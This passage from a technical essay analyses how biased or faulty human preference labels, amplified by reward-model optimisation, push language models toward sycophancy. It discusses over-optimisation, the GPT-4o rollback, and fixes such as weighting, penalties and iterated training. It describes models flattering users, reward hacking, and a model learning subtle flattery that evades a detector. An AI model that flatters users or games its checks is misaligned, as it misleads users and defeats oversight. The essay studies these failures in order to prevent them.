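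In this test, the "chosen" answer was always the most popular one in the country's survey. A few careless respondents would rarely change the most popular answer, so we can learn little from the experiment about raters whose individual labels are used directly in training.

For example, if a site's raters click at random, no model can predict their labels better than a coin toss, so the site's average loss never falls below ln 2, or 0.693. In the clear case from the ten-site example, a model that correctly predicts that 70% of careful raters prefer A has a loss of 0.611 at a careful site and 0.780 at the random one.

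If all ten sites share one set of scores, the only way to reduce the random site's loss is to move the prediction towards 50%. Minimising the worst site's loss therefore reduces the score difference between A and B to zero, whereas pooling would have reduced that difference by only 11%.

| Tenth site | Clear case, pooled | Clear case, worst-group | Near-tie, pooled | Near-tie, worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
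| Careful | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Clicks at random | 0.754 | 0 | 0.072 | 0 |
| Always chooses B | 0.532 | 0 | −0.128 | 0 |
| Honestly prefers B 70% of the time | 0.663 | 0 | −0.008 | 0 |

Worst-group training on a single kind of comparison produces the preference of the site closest to an even split if every site leans towards the same response, and an even split if sites lean in opposite directions. It therefore responds to random clicking, constant bias and honest disagreement in the same way. It does better than pooling in one case, where the tenth site always chooses B in the near-tie. Pooling then reverses the preference, while worst-group training produces a tie.

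Ramesh and colleagues avoid part of this problem by adding the rater's group to the prompt, so the model can learn different preferences for different groups. It could then predict 50% for the random site and 70% for the others. But the random site would still have the highest loss, so its weight would keep growing. With equal starting weights and a step size of 0.01, it would rise from 10% to 90% after about 5,300 updates, even if the model already fitted every site as well as possible. The nine careful sites would then share the remaining 10%.

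Honest raters who contradict themselves, like some of those in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, can attract weight in the same way.

### What happened in earlier experiments

Researchers saw this failure in classifiers before anyone applied the method to preference data. In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) trained a simple classifier on three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, with 20% of the labels flipped in one of the large groups. The classifier was too simple to memorise the wrong labels, so that group's loss stayed high. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the standard form of worst-group training, ended up training only on the group with the flipped labels.

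Their own method instead gives more weight to the group whose training most reduces the average loss across all groups. On clean test data, it cut the worst group's loss from 0.35 to 0.25. It works well when groups share a right answer and differ in the quality of their labels. With preferences, however, it would give little weight to an honest minority that wants the opposite of the majority, because training on that minority raises the others' loss.

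In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied a version of DRO that works without group labels and concentrates on the worst-fitting individual examples. After they removed 1,000 of the worst-fitting examples from a dataset for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, DRO worked well. When they then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training did only slightly worse, but DRO became much less accurate and its results varied widely during training.

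The paper's remedy, also called DORO, discards a small share of the worst-fitting examples in each batch, then concentrates training on the worst-fitting of the rest. The table gives accuracy on the worst-served group for one version of the method.

| Task | Ordinary training | DRO | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict reoffending | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Recognise blond hair in photographs | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
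| Detect toxic comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

On the photograph task, a model trained the ordinary way was right 95% of the time overall but only 54% of the time for the worst-served group. Gaps like this are why people use DRO despite its weaknesses. On the other two tasks, DRO did no better than ordinary training until the researchers added the discarding step. They chose the best version of each model using validation data with known group labels, so a buyer who copies the method needs trustworthy labels from every group.

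More recent methods try to protect against both faulty labels and neglected groups. *TPO* (2026) makes DPO training robust to label errors, changes in the prompts and shifts in the group weights. Its protection against label errors also limits how far training can push two responses' scores apart. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) assumes that each comparison's recorded preference may be wrong by a limited amount and trains for the worst case within that limit. This guards against errors in individual comparisons but doesn't identify a faulty group.

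In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) prove an error bound for group DRO that holds even when some labels are arbitrarily wrong. The bound grows with the best model's error on its worst group, so one group with very unreliable labels weakens the guarantee for every group. The proof covers a single artificial neuron, which is far simpler than a reward model.

### Capping a group's weight

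Ramesh and colleagues offer a compromise between average and worst-group performance. Training minimises

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × worst group's loss

χ (chi) runs from 0, which is ordinary averaging, to 1, which is pure worst-group training. It also caps the weights. With ten equal sites and χ = 0.2, no site's weight can exceed 0.8 × 10% + 20% = 28%.

| χ | Largest possible weight for one site | Score difference if the tenth site clicks at random | Score difference if the tenth site honestly prefers B 70% of the time |
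|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.754 | 0.663 |
| 0.2 | 28% | 0.593 | 0.356 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.364 | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

These figures are for the clear case, in which all sites share one set of scores. Raising χ gives more influence to an honest minority, but also to a random site. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ for future work. They also say that their method offers little advantage when groups are similar in size and equally hard to learn. A buyer with such groups can therefore avoid the risk by pooling.

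Cao and colleagues use a softer limit, a penalty that grows as the weights move away from equality. The penalty discourages extreme weights without setting a firm maximum.

A buyer can also cap population weights, and Sana and colleagues suggest doing so when a few raters would otherwise carry most of the weight. In the example with the 2% group, a cap of 3 instead of 6 reduces the group's share of the signal to 6% and its bogus raters' share to 2%. A then stays narrowly ahead, with 51% of the weighted labels, and the effective sample size rises to about 9,200. However, the cap also reduces the share of the group's honest members from 8% to 4%.

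### Pulling small groups towards the average

Partial pooling assumes that an unusual result from a small group may be partly due to chance or error. It suits systems that estimate a separate preference for each group:

estimate = λ × group's own rate + (1 − λ) × overall rate, where λ = n / (n + k)

n is the number of comparisons from the group, and k is the variance of a single choice divided by the variance of true preferences between groups. A choice between two responses has a variance of at most 0.25. If groups' true preferences typically differ from the overall rate by about 5 percentage points, their variance is 0.0025, so k is about 100. With 200 comparisons, λ is then two-thirds.

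Suppose 70% of honest raters prefer A, both in this group and overall, but a third of the group's raters are bogus and always choose B. The group's own labels favour A only 46.7% of the time. Partial pooling raises the estimate to 54.4%, which restores the preference for A.

If the group were entirely honest and really did prefer B, partial pooling would still make the same change, reversing the group's estimated preference. With 2,000 comparisons, λ would be 95% and the estimate would be 47.8%, which still favors B. The safeguard therefore distorts honest groups' preferences least when they supply enough comparisons to show that they really differ.

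### Discarding what fits worst

Discarding the worst-fitting comparisons, as DORO does, is riskier with preferences than with facts. In the clear case with one random site, 32% of all labels favour B. Careful raters account for 27 of those percentage points and the random site for 5. If the buyer discards the worst-fitting 10% of comparisons, all the discarded ones will be votes for B, and about 84% will come from careful raters. The score difference then rises from 0.754 to 1.128, well above the 0.847 that careful raters alone would produce.

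Zhai and colleagues found that discarding too much data also hurts when there is a right answer. On the photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group peaked when they discarded 0.5% of the data and fell when they discarded more. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so a slightly larger cut could in principle have removed the whole group.

A gentler option is to limit how much an outlying comparison can affect training. *PORT* (2026) cites Winsorized DPO, a variant of DPO that does this. This preserves some influence for honest minority votes, but also for bogus ones.

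*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) raises the weight only of groups that simple features can describe, such as the background of a photograph. Randomly mislabelled examples have no such feature in common, so the method can't single them out. But a faulty site could still get extra weight, because its raters all share an employer or a language, which may make the site easy to describe. An honest minority whose members share an opinion but no simple feature would get no extra weight.

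### Checking raters before weighting them

It is safest to check for bogus raters before calculating the weights. If the checks in the 2% group remove every bogus rater and keep every honest one, 133 comparisons remain. Giving them 12% of the signal requires a weight of 9 and lowers the effective sample size to about 5,300. This is less precise than weighting the unchecked group, but the bogus raters' share of the signal falls from 4% to zero.

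Real checks also remove honest raters. If they remove 30% of the group's honest raters, only 93 of its comparisons remain, each with a weight of nearly 13, and the effective sample size falls to about 4,300. If the checks rely on agreement between raters, they could also remove much of what distinguishes the group's preferences, even though weighting restores its full 12% share.

A buyer can avoid giving the group extra weight by collecting more data from it. Adding about 1,200 comparisons from verified members to the 133 honest ones would bring the group to 12% of the pool at ordinary weight. If the buyer can't collect that many, it can combine a cap with the weights and report the group's results separately, along with how many people supplied the comparisons.

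## Optimising the model against a faulty reward

Faulty comparisons affect users only through what the language model learns from the scores. Optimisation multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(β × score difference), where β is the strength of optimisation. A barely visible bias in the scores can therefore make the model consistently favour one kind of response if β is large, while a larger bias can leave the model almost unchanged if β is small.

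### How far one faulty site moves the model

In the ten-site example, the base model agrees with the user's false belief 20% of the time, so the odds of response B over response A start at 0.25. Suppose the team trains with β = 10, which is β = 0.1 in DPO's inverse convention.

In the near-tie with careful raters, the correction scores 0.080 higher than B. Training multiplies the odds of B by e^(−0.80), or 0.45, so the model agrees with the user 10.1% of the time. If one site always chooses B, B scores 0.128 higher than the correction. Training then multiplies the odds of B by e^1.28, or 3.6, and the model agrees with the user 47.4% of the time.

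| Case | The faulty site | Labels favouring B | Model gives B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | None | 48.0% | 10.1% | – |
| Near-tie | Clicks at random | 48.2% | 10.8% | 3.8 |
| Near-tie | Always chooses B | 53.2% | 47.4% | 7.2 |
| Clear case | None | 30.0% | 0.005% | – |
| Clear case | Clicks at random | 32.0% | 0.013% | 0.004 |
| Clear case | Always chooses B | 37.0% | 0.12% | 0.02 |

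The always-B site moved the near-tie labels by 5.2 percentage points and the model's behaviour by 37 points, about seven times as much. In the clear case, it moved the labels by 7 points but the model's behaviour by only 0.1 points, because the correction still scored much higher.

Pan and colleagues write that optimisation amplifies the errors that noisy labels cause. This is true of the near-tie, even when the noise comes from random clicking, but false of the clear case.

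A higher gain can come with less harm. In the medicine example, where the always-B site supplied 60% of one subject's labels, B scored 0.944 higher. With β = 10, the model would give the false answer 99.97% of the time. The gain is only 2.4 because the labels had already moved by 42 points. The random site's gain in the near-tie is higher, at 3.8, but the behaviour moved by less than one point.

### A formula for the gain

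Let p be the share of labels that favour B, and q the share of the time that the trained model gives B. If the reward model fits the labels exactly, the score difference is the log-odds of p, so

log-odds of q = log-odds of the base model's rate + β × log-odds of p

A small change in p changes its log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Training multiplies that change by β. A small change in the log-odds of q then changes q itself by q(1 − q) times as much. Multiplying the three factors gives the gain for a small shift in the labels:

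local gain = β × q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p))

In the near-tie with careful raters, p is 48% and q is 10.1%, so the local gain is 10 × 0.091/0.250, or 3.6. It rises to 10 as the always-B site pushes the model towards an even split. The 7.2 figure is its average over the whole shift. In the clear case, q is so close to zero that the local gain starts at 0.0025 and rises only to 0.05.

The denominator, p(1 − p), matters little for most comparisons, since it falls only from 0.25 at an even split to 0.21 at 70–30. The gain depends mainly on the pressure and on how close the trained model is to showing the behaviour half the time. At β = 10 and near-even labels, the gain exceeds 1 whenever the model shows the behaviour between about 3% and 97% of the time.

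A base model that rarely flatters gives some protection. If the base model agreed with the false belief 1% of the time instead of 20%, the always-B site would raise the trained model's rate in the near-tie from 0.5% to 3.5%, a gain of 0.6.

The formula also applies to biases that no single site causes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect optimisation to amplify any bias that raters under strain share. If the 3-point shift in the earlier illustration of their hypothesis favoured B, it would raise agreement in the near-tie from 10.1% to 27%.

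All of this assumes that there are only two kinds of response and that all responses of the same kind have the same reward. Real rewards vary within each kind, because some flattering answers are better written than others.

### When rewards vary within each kind

Shapira and colleagues drop that assumption. They give each of the base model's responses the weight e^(β × reward) and prove that

change in the rate of a behaviour = covariance of the behaviour with the weight / average weight

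The behaviour counts as 1 if a response shows it and 0 if not. Optimisation therefore increases flattery exactly when the base model's flattering responses have a higher average weight than its other responses. With b as the base model's rate of flattery, the change is

b(1 − b) × (average weight of flattering responses − average weight of the rest) / average weight of all responses

In the near-tie with the always-B site, a flattering response has 3.60 times the weight of a correction. This raises the model's share of flattering responses by 0.2 × 0.8 × 2.60/1.52, or 27.4 percentage points, from 20% to the 47.4% above.

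Under weak pressure, the weight is roughly 1 + β × reward, so flattery increases if flattering responses have a higher mean reward than corrections. The researchers call this difference in means the mean reward gap.

Strong pressure can break this rule, because a few responses with very high rewards come to dominate the average weight. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a counterexample, which is adapted here by swapping its two groups. Every correction has a reward of 1. Of the flattering responses, 99% have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 3, so their mean reward is 0.03. If the base model flatters 20% of the time, training at β = 1 halves that rate to 10%. At β = 5, the model flatters 98% of the time, almost always with one of the responses rewarded 3.

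A team that tested the model only at low optimisation pressure would conclude that the reward discourages flattery. The team needs to repeat the test whenever it increases the pressure, and to read the highest-scoring responses as well as compare averages.

### Tracing the tilt back to the comparisons

Only comparisons of a flattering response with a correcting one, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs, can create a reward gap between the two kinds. For each mixed pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the flattering response, then average these to get the mixed-pair bias statistic. If people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, this statistic equals the mean reward gap.

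The average log-odds can favour correction even when most votes favour flattery. Suppose raters prefer the flattering response 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is dangerous. They then prefer flattery in 54% of all these comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.41 in the first group and −4.60 in the second, so their average is −0.09 and the mean reward gap favours correction.

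If the reward model fits imperfectly, a small positive statistic proves nothing. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward gap is at least

mixed-pair bias − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the mixed pairs, and all the true and predicted preferences lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and preferences between 20% and 80%, the deduction is 0.125, just below the near-tie's tilt of 0.128. The researchers also construct a case with four responses whose preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, and in which the statistic is 0.316 but the fitted reward gap is −0.066.

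The bias they describe is a preference for whatever the user believes, so it can be positive for prompts on both sides of a political dispute. A buyer can't remove it by balancing a dataset between left-wing and right-wing users. The buyer has to collect mixed pairs on purpose, with several raters for each pair, and calculate the statistic separately for each site and subject.

### Best-of-N depends only on the order

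For best-of-N, Shapira and colleagues replace the exponential weight with a power of the response's rank:

change in the rate of a behaviour = N × covariance of the behaviour with U^(N − 1)

U is the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than the given response. Unlike the exponential formula, this formula describes the sampling exactly, provided no two draws tie for the highest score.

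In the two-response example, the system returns the lower-scoring kind of response only if all N draws are of that kind. With four draws, the base model produces at least one flattering response 59% of the time and only flattering responses 0.16% of the time. In the near-tie, the always-B site therefore raises agreement from 0.16% to 59%, a gain of 11. With ten draws, agreement reaches 89%.

Random clicking has no effect here as long as there are enough comparisons to keep the two scores in the right order. The always-B site also has no effect in the clear case. But once a site has reversed the order, a score difference of 0.001 does as much damage as a difference of 1. Real scores overlap, so the damage increases less abruptly.

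### Tilts in public reward models

To see how common a positive reward gap is, Shapira and colleagues tested three openly available reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. In each prompt, the user asked a factual question and either added pressure, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?"

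For each prompt, they generated 128 responses, instructing the language model to support the user's stance in 64 and to put accuracy first in the other 64. The supportive responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

They then split the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model. Agreement rose with N on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. That language model also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

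This is good evidence that ordinary comparison data can produce the tilt without any fraud, but weaker evidence about the tilt's size. The two sets of instructions changed the style of the responses as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so some of the gap may come from a preference for an encouraging tone.

The even split of 64 and 64 also doesn't show how often a model would flatter unprompted. Even a prompt with a large gap produces little change if the base model almost never agrees with the error, because b(1 − b) is then close to zero. The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and the researchers say the predicted effect could change if either assumption fails.

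### Over-optimisation with perfect labels

Optimising a language model too far against a reward model can make its outputs worse, even when the reward model was trained on error-free labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement to label comparisons without error. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised language models against them, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

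They fitted a curve for each method, with d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and c as constants:

- best-of-N: gold score = d(a − c × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − c × log d)

A system loses everything it gained at twice the best point's d (four times its KL divergence) on the first curve, and at about 7.4 times the best point's KL divergence on the second. The researchers fitted the best-of-N curve to results from up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

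Their analysis also separates two kinds of error. If a reward equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, then selecting for high reward selects partly for noise. When the noise varies as much as the true value, half of the apparent improvement is real. But the true value never falls, however hard one optimises. Since it did fall in the experiment, the reward models must have had other errors, such as a tendency to overrate certain unfamiliar responses. This matches the distinction between random rater error, which wastes some of the optimisation, and systematic rater error, which makes the optimisation work against the buyer's interests.

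DPO also over-optimises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, at seven levels of optimisation pressure. Summary quality, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. Under high pressure, quality peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. The largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO, one of the related methods, which aims for a fixed margin between two responses.

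In the study, the quality of a DPO model's summaries was almost unrelated to its training loss or to how accurately it ranked pairs of responses, so monitoring training by these statistics can mislead.

The newest of these studies asks how much pressure a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for an idealised model: the achievable improvement grows roughly as

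√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the buyer allows. Raising K beyond about log M brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. More comparisons raise this limit very little. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons increases log M by 25% and the achievable improvement by about 12%.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-N sampling with up to 8,192 draws. The curve fitted closely, and slightly less well when random disagreement changed 33.6% of the labels. They did not use human labels or train a language model against the rewards.

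The noise in that test did not favour any kind of response, so the rule does not protect against a shared bias. A buyer whose pool includes the always-B site would collect more comparisons, conclude that they justify stronger optimisation, and end up with a model that flatters more.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day. Its two accounts of the episode are the best public record of a weighting decision that changed a deployed model's behaviour.

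The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the response, and their relative weights affect the result. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and how recent its data was.

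Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

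Weights alone could have this effect. For example, suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 higher than a flattering response, user ratings score the flattering response 0.5 higher, and the company uses a weighted sum of the two. As before, the base model flatters 20% of the time and β is 10.

| Weight on user ratings | Combined lead of the correction | Model flatters |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 1.2% |
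| 20% | 0.14 | 5.8% |
| 40% | −0.02 | 23.4% |
| 50% | −0.10 | 40.5% |

Each user's rating stays the same across these rows. As far as either account indicates, the ratings came from real users who honestly reported what they liked, so none of the checks for fraud would have found anything. OpenAI's mistake was to give these ratings too much weight and to treat a rating of how pleasant a reply felt as a measure of how good it was.

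These users were also rating replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they are more likely to share the belief the prompt expresses. Nobody has yet shown this to be the cause, but a buyer can test it cheaply by having other raters judge a sample of the same replies.

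OpenAI's checks failed for a related reason. The new model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to decide a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model, but the trial relied on the same kind of judgement as the ratings used in training, so it was unlikely to expose bias in those ratings. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the user results were positive.

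The company then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The last of these also changes the source of the feedback, because people judge a reply after they have lived with its consequences.

### Less pressure and earlier stopping

The simplest control is to lower β. This table shows how often the model flatters when the pool includes the always-B site and the prompts are half near-ties and half clear cases.

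| β | Near-tie | Clear case | Average | Average with careful raters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 22.1% | 12.8% | 17.5% | 14.2% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 4.8% | 15.8% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 47.4% | 0.1% | 23.8% | 5.1% |
| 30 | 92.1% | Under 0.1% | 46.1% | 1.1% |

Lower pressure reduces flattery where the site has reversed the preference and increases it where the preference survived. With these prompts, the best compromise is a β of about 3. With careful raters, flattery keeps falling as β rises, so the faulty site harms the buyer both by teaching the model wrongly and by forcing the buyer to forgo improvement to limit the damage. *PIRA* (2025) makes a similar criticism of limits on divergence in general, which often leave some of a model's potential unused.

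Stopping training early has much the same effect as penalising divergence more strongly. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Neither control protects equally against every bias. Rafailov and colleagues found that models kept close to their starting point relied more on response length than models allowed to move further. They suggest that a model with little room to change learns the simplest pattern in the data first. If careless raters tend to choose the longer response, such a model may learn that habit before anything subtler. Correcting the training objective for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

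To choose a stopping point, a buyer should save several versions of the model during training and have independent raters compare them on each subject. The reward can't show when to stop, because it keeps rising after quality has begun to fall.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same response. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three common ways to combine the scores: take their average, take the lowest, or reduce the average when the models disagree. The last two discourage the language model from producing responses that only one reward model overrates.

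Ensembles help most when their members make different mistakes. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles of reward models are more robust when their members are built on separately pretrained language models than when they share a pretrained model and differ only in the random start of their fine-tuning. Even the more diverse ensembles sometimes fail because all their members share certain faults.

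Shared labels are an obvious source of such faults. If a buyer trains five reward models on the near-tie pool with the always-B site, all five will learn a score difference of about −0.128. Because the models agree, every method of combining them will favour B. An ensemble can reduce chance errors in training, but it doesn't protect against consistent errors in the data.

A buyer could instead train one reward model for each site. In the near-tie, nine models would score the correction 0.080 higher than B, and the tenth, trained only on votes for B, would score B higher by as much as its training allowed. If that margin were 3 points, the average of the ten differences would be −0.23, which is worse than pooling the labels. The median would be 0.080, the same as without the faulty site. However, each reward model would have only a tenth of the data, and the median also ignores an honest site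 that differs from the rest. This method fails completely on a subject that one site dominates.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites an earlier experiment in which using disagreement between reward models to choose which comparisons people should label next worked no better than choosing at random.

### Penalising agreement

If a buyer knows which behaviour the labels wrongly favour, it can subtract a penalty from the reward of every response that shows it. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing flattery:

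corrected reward = reward − λ × A

A is 1 if the response endorses a false belief of the user's and 0 otherwise. The penalty is

λ = (1/β) × log(average weight of flattering responses / average weight of the rest), or zero if that is negative

The weights are again e^(β × reward). Among all models that flatter no more than the base model, the one trained on this corrected reward is closest to the one that ordinary training would have produced. It should therefore keep as much as possible of what else raters taught it. The researchers have proved this but have not tested it on a trained model. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a penalty of this kind reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

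In the near-tie with the always-B site, λ is 0.128, exactly B's lead, so the two responses have equal rewards and flattery falls from 47.4% back to the base model's 20%. Careful labels would have lowered it to 10.1%, so the gain falls from 7 to 1.9 but stays above 1. The penalty keeps the model from getting worse than it was before training, but doesn't produce the improvement that careful labels would have.

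Calculating λ for each prompt is impractical, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty limits flattery only on average. For the even mix of near-ties and clear cases at β = 10, a λ of 0.03 is enough to bring the average back to 20%, but the model still flatters in 40% of the near-ties. A buyer who uses one penalty should set it high enough for the subject where flattery is worst.

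The method also depends on software to detect, during training, whether the user's belief is false and whether the response endorses it. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model as judge, a small model trained for the purpose, or a probe of the language model's internal activity. They warn that people often imply their beliefs without stating them, that neutrality can be hard to distinguish from mild endorsement, and that the model being trained may learn to exploit any systematic mistakes in the detector.

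Suppose a fifth of the base model's flattering responses are subtle, and the detector misses all of them. With λ at 0.128, the penalty cancels the advantage of blatant flattery but not of subtle flattery, so training makes subtle flattery more common. Total flattery rises from 20% in the base model to 27.5%, nearly half of it subtle. The flattery that the detector catches falls from 16% to 14.5%, so a team that checked the finished model with the same detector would report an improvement.

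Anthropic has already used a classifier to measure sycophancy in conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. According to Anthropic figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in May 2026, the classifier flagged 9% of these conversations overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Such conversations often involve no fact that can be checked, so a penalty that applies only to false beliefs would leave much of this flattery unpenalised.

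## How errors spread to later rounds, automated graders and other tasks

The calculations so far assume the model is trained once, on one set of comparisons. In practice, companies collect new comparisons of the trained model's responses and train again. They also use old ratings to build automated graders, and a model can apply what it learned in one subject to others. An error can therefore spread beyond the comparisons that introduced it.

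### When new comparisons correct the model

In each round of iterated RLHF, the latest model writes responses, raters compare them, and the team fits a new reward model and optimises against it. Repeating this can correct a reward model that overrates some kind of response, because optimisation makes that kind of response common in the next batch, where careful raters mark it down.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a small language model with 410 million parameters. In each round, a much larger "gold" reward model stood in for the raters and labelled responses to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three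 rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained at the end.

The reward model did best when the team trained it on the comparisons from every round, not just the latest. Restarting the language model from the same point each round was the most reliable choice. When the team instead continued training the previous round's model, that model couldn't recover from over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the model's responses becoming less varied.

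Because the gold model's labels were correct by definition, the experiment shows that new rounds can correct faults that arise in the reward model, but it did not test whether they can correct faults in the ratings.

### When the same site renews the error

If a faulty site stays in the pool, each round repeats its error. The next table uses the near-tie from the ten-site example, including the site that always chooses B. It assumes a β of 10, a base model that flatters 20% of the time and the same number of comparisons in each round. In the last two columns, a careful site replaces the faulty one after the first round.

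| Round | Site stays, continue from latest model | Site stays, restart from base model | Site replaced, continue from latest model | Site replaced, restart and pool all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| 2 | 76.4% | 47.4% | 28.8% | 24.1% |
| 3 | 92.1% | 47.4% | 15.4% | 18.3% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 47.4% | 7.5% | 15.9% |

Continuing from the latest model multiplies the odds of flattery by 3.6 each round, so three rounds at a β of 10 have the same effect as one round at 30. With careful labels throughout, the model would flatter only 1% of the time after four rounds. The gain therefore grows from 7 after one round to about 19 after four. Restarting from the base model each round stops this growth but doesn't remove the first round's error.

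The third column is optimistic because it rests on the assumption that a model can unlearn flattery as easily as it learned it. The last column shows a drawback of pooling every round's data. Pooling worked best for Wolf and colleagues because their old labels were sound, but here the old labels still include the faulty site's. If the buyer drops that site's comparisons and restarts, flattery falls to 10.1% at once, but the buyer can do this only if it recorded which site supplied each comparison.

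Length bias is the best-documented case of an error that is reintroduced in each training round. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds of DPO, using the same reward model in every round. The final responses were about four times as long as the starting model's and nearly three times as long as GPT-4's. The model beat GPT-4 in 57.6% of comparisons, but only 45.5% after a correction for length. With a length penalty from the second round on, the responses stayed about as long as GPT-4's and the corrected figure rose to 50.5%.

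Some methods let the language model label its own responses. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) traces length bias to human raters' preference for longer answers, which repeated self-labelling amplifies. Without correction, the responses this method labelled as winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. With a length penalty, they were on average 21 characters shorter. *AIPO* (2024) also found that repeated training on generated comparisons improved performance but made length exploitation worse.

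Length is easy to penalise because it is easy to measure. If a team doesn't know which habit its labels favour, it can't penalise that habit.

### Errors that careful raters can't see

An error can also survive when every rater is careful. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose better answers also tended to contain an irrelevant keyword. GPT-4.1, standing in for the raters, chose the better answers and so usually chose the ones with the keyword. When two answers had similar content, it preferred the one without the keyword 79% of the time. People surveyed made choices in much the same pattern as GPT-4.1's rankings. After one round of training, the share of responses containing the keyword rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

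The researchers then ran further rounds, adding new comparisons to the old ones and restarting from the initial model each time. The keyword spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth, and the fifth largely suppressed it, but response quality also improved more slowly.

This correction was accidental. By then, both responses in most new pairs contained the keyword, so choosing between them no longer rewarded it. Raters can only judge a habit directly when one response shows it and the other doesn't. If a model flatters 47% of the time, about half of its pairs are mixed in this way, but if it flatters 98% of the time, fewer than one in twenty are. A buyer who wants raters to correct an entrenched habit should add responses from an earlier model, or ask the current one to respond without the habit.

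Hahm and colleagues also showed that an old dataset can pass the habit to a different model. They trained reward models on the skewed comparisons and used them on two models that had no link between quality and the keyword. The keyword rate rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. In a separate test, they mixed 0%, 3% or 5% of skewed pairs into ordinary comparisons, and amplification appeared at 5%. This test covered one habit in one setup, so a buyer can't treat 3% as a safe limit.

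### Graders trained on human ratings

An automated grader is a model that judges responses in place of a human rater. A reward model is one kind, and a chatbot with written grading instructions is another. Companies train graders on human ratings, or adjust them until they agree with those ratings, and then use them to judge far more responses than people could read.

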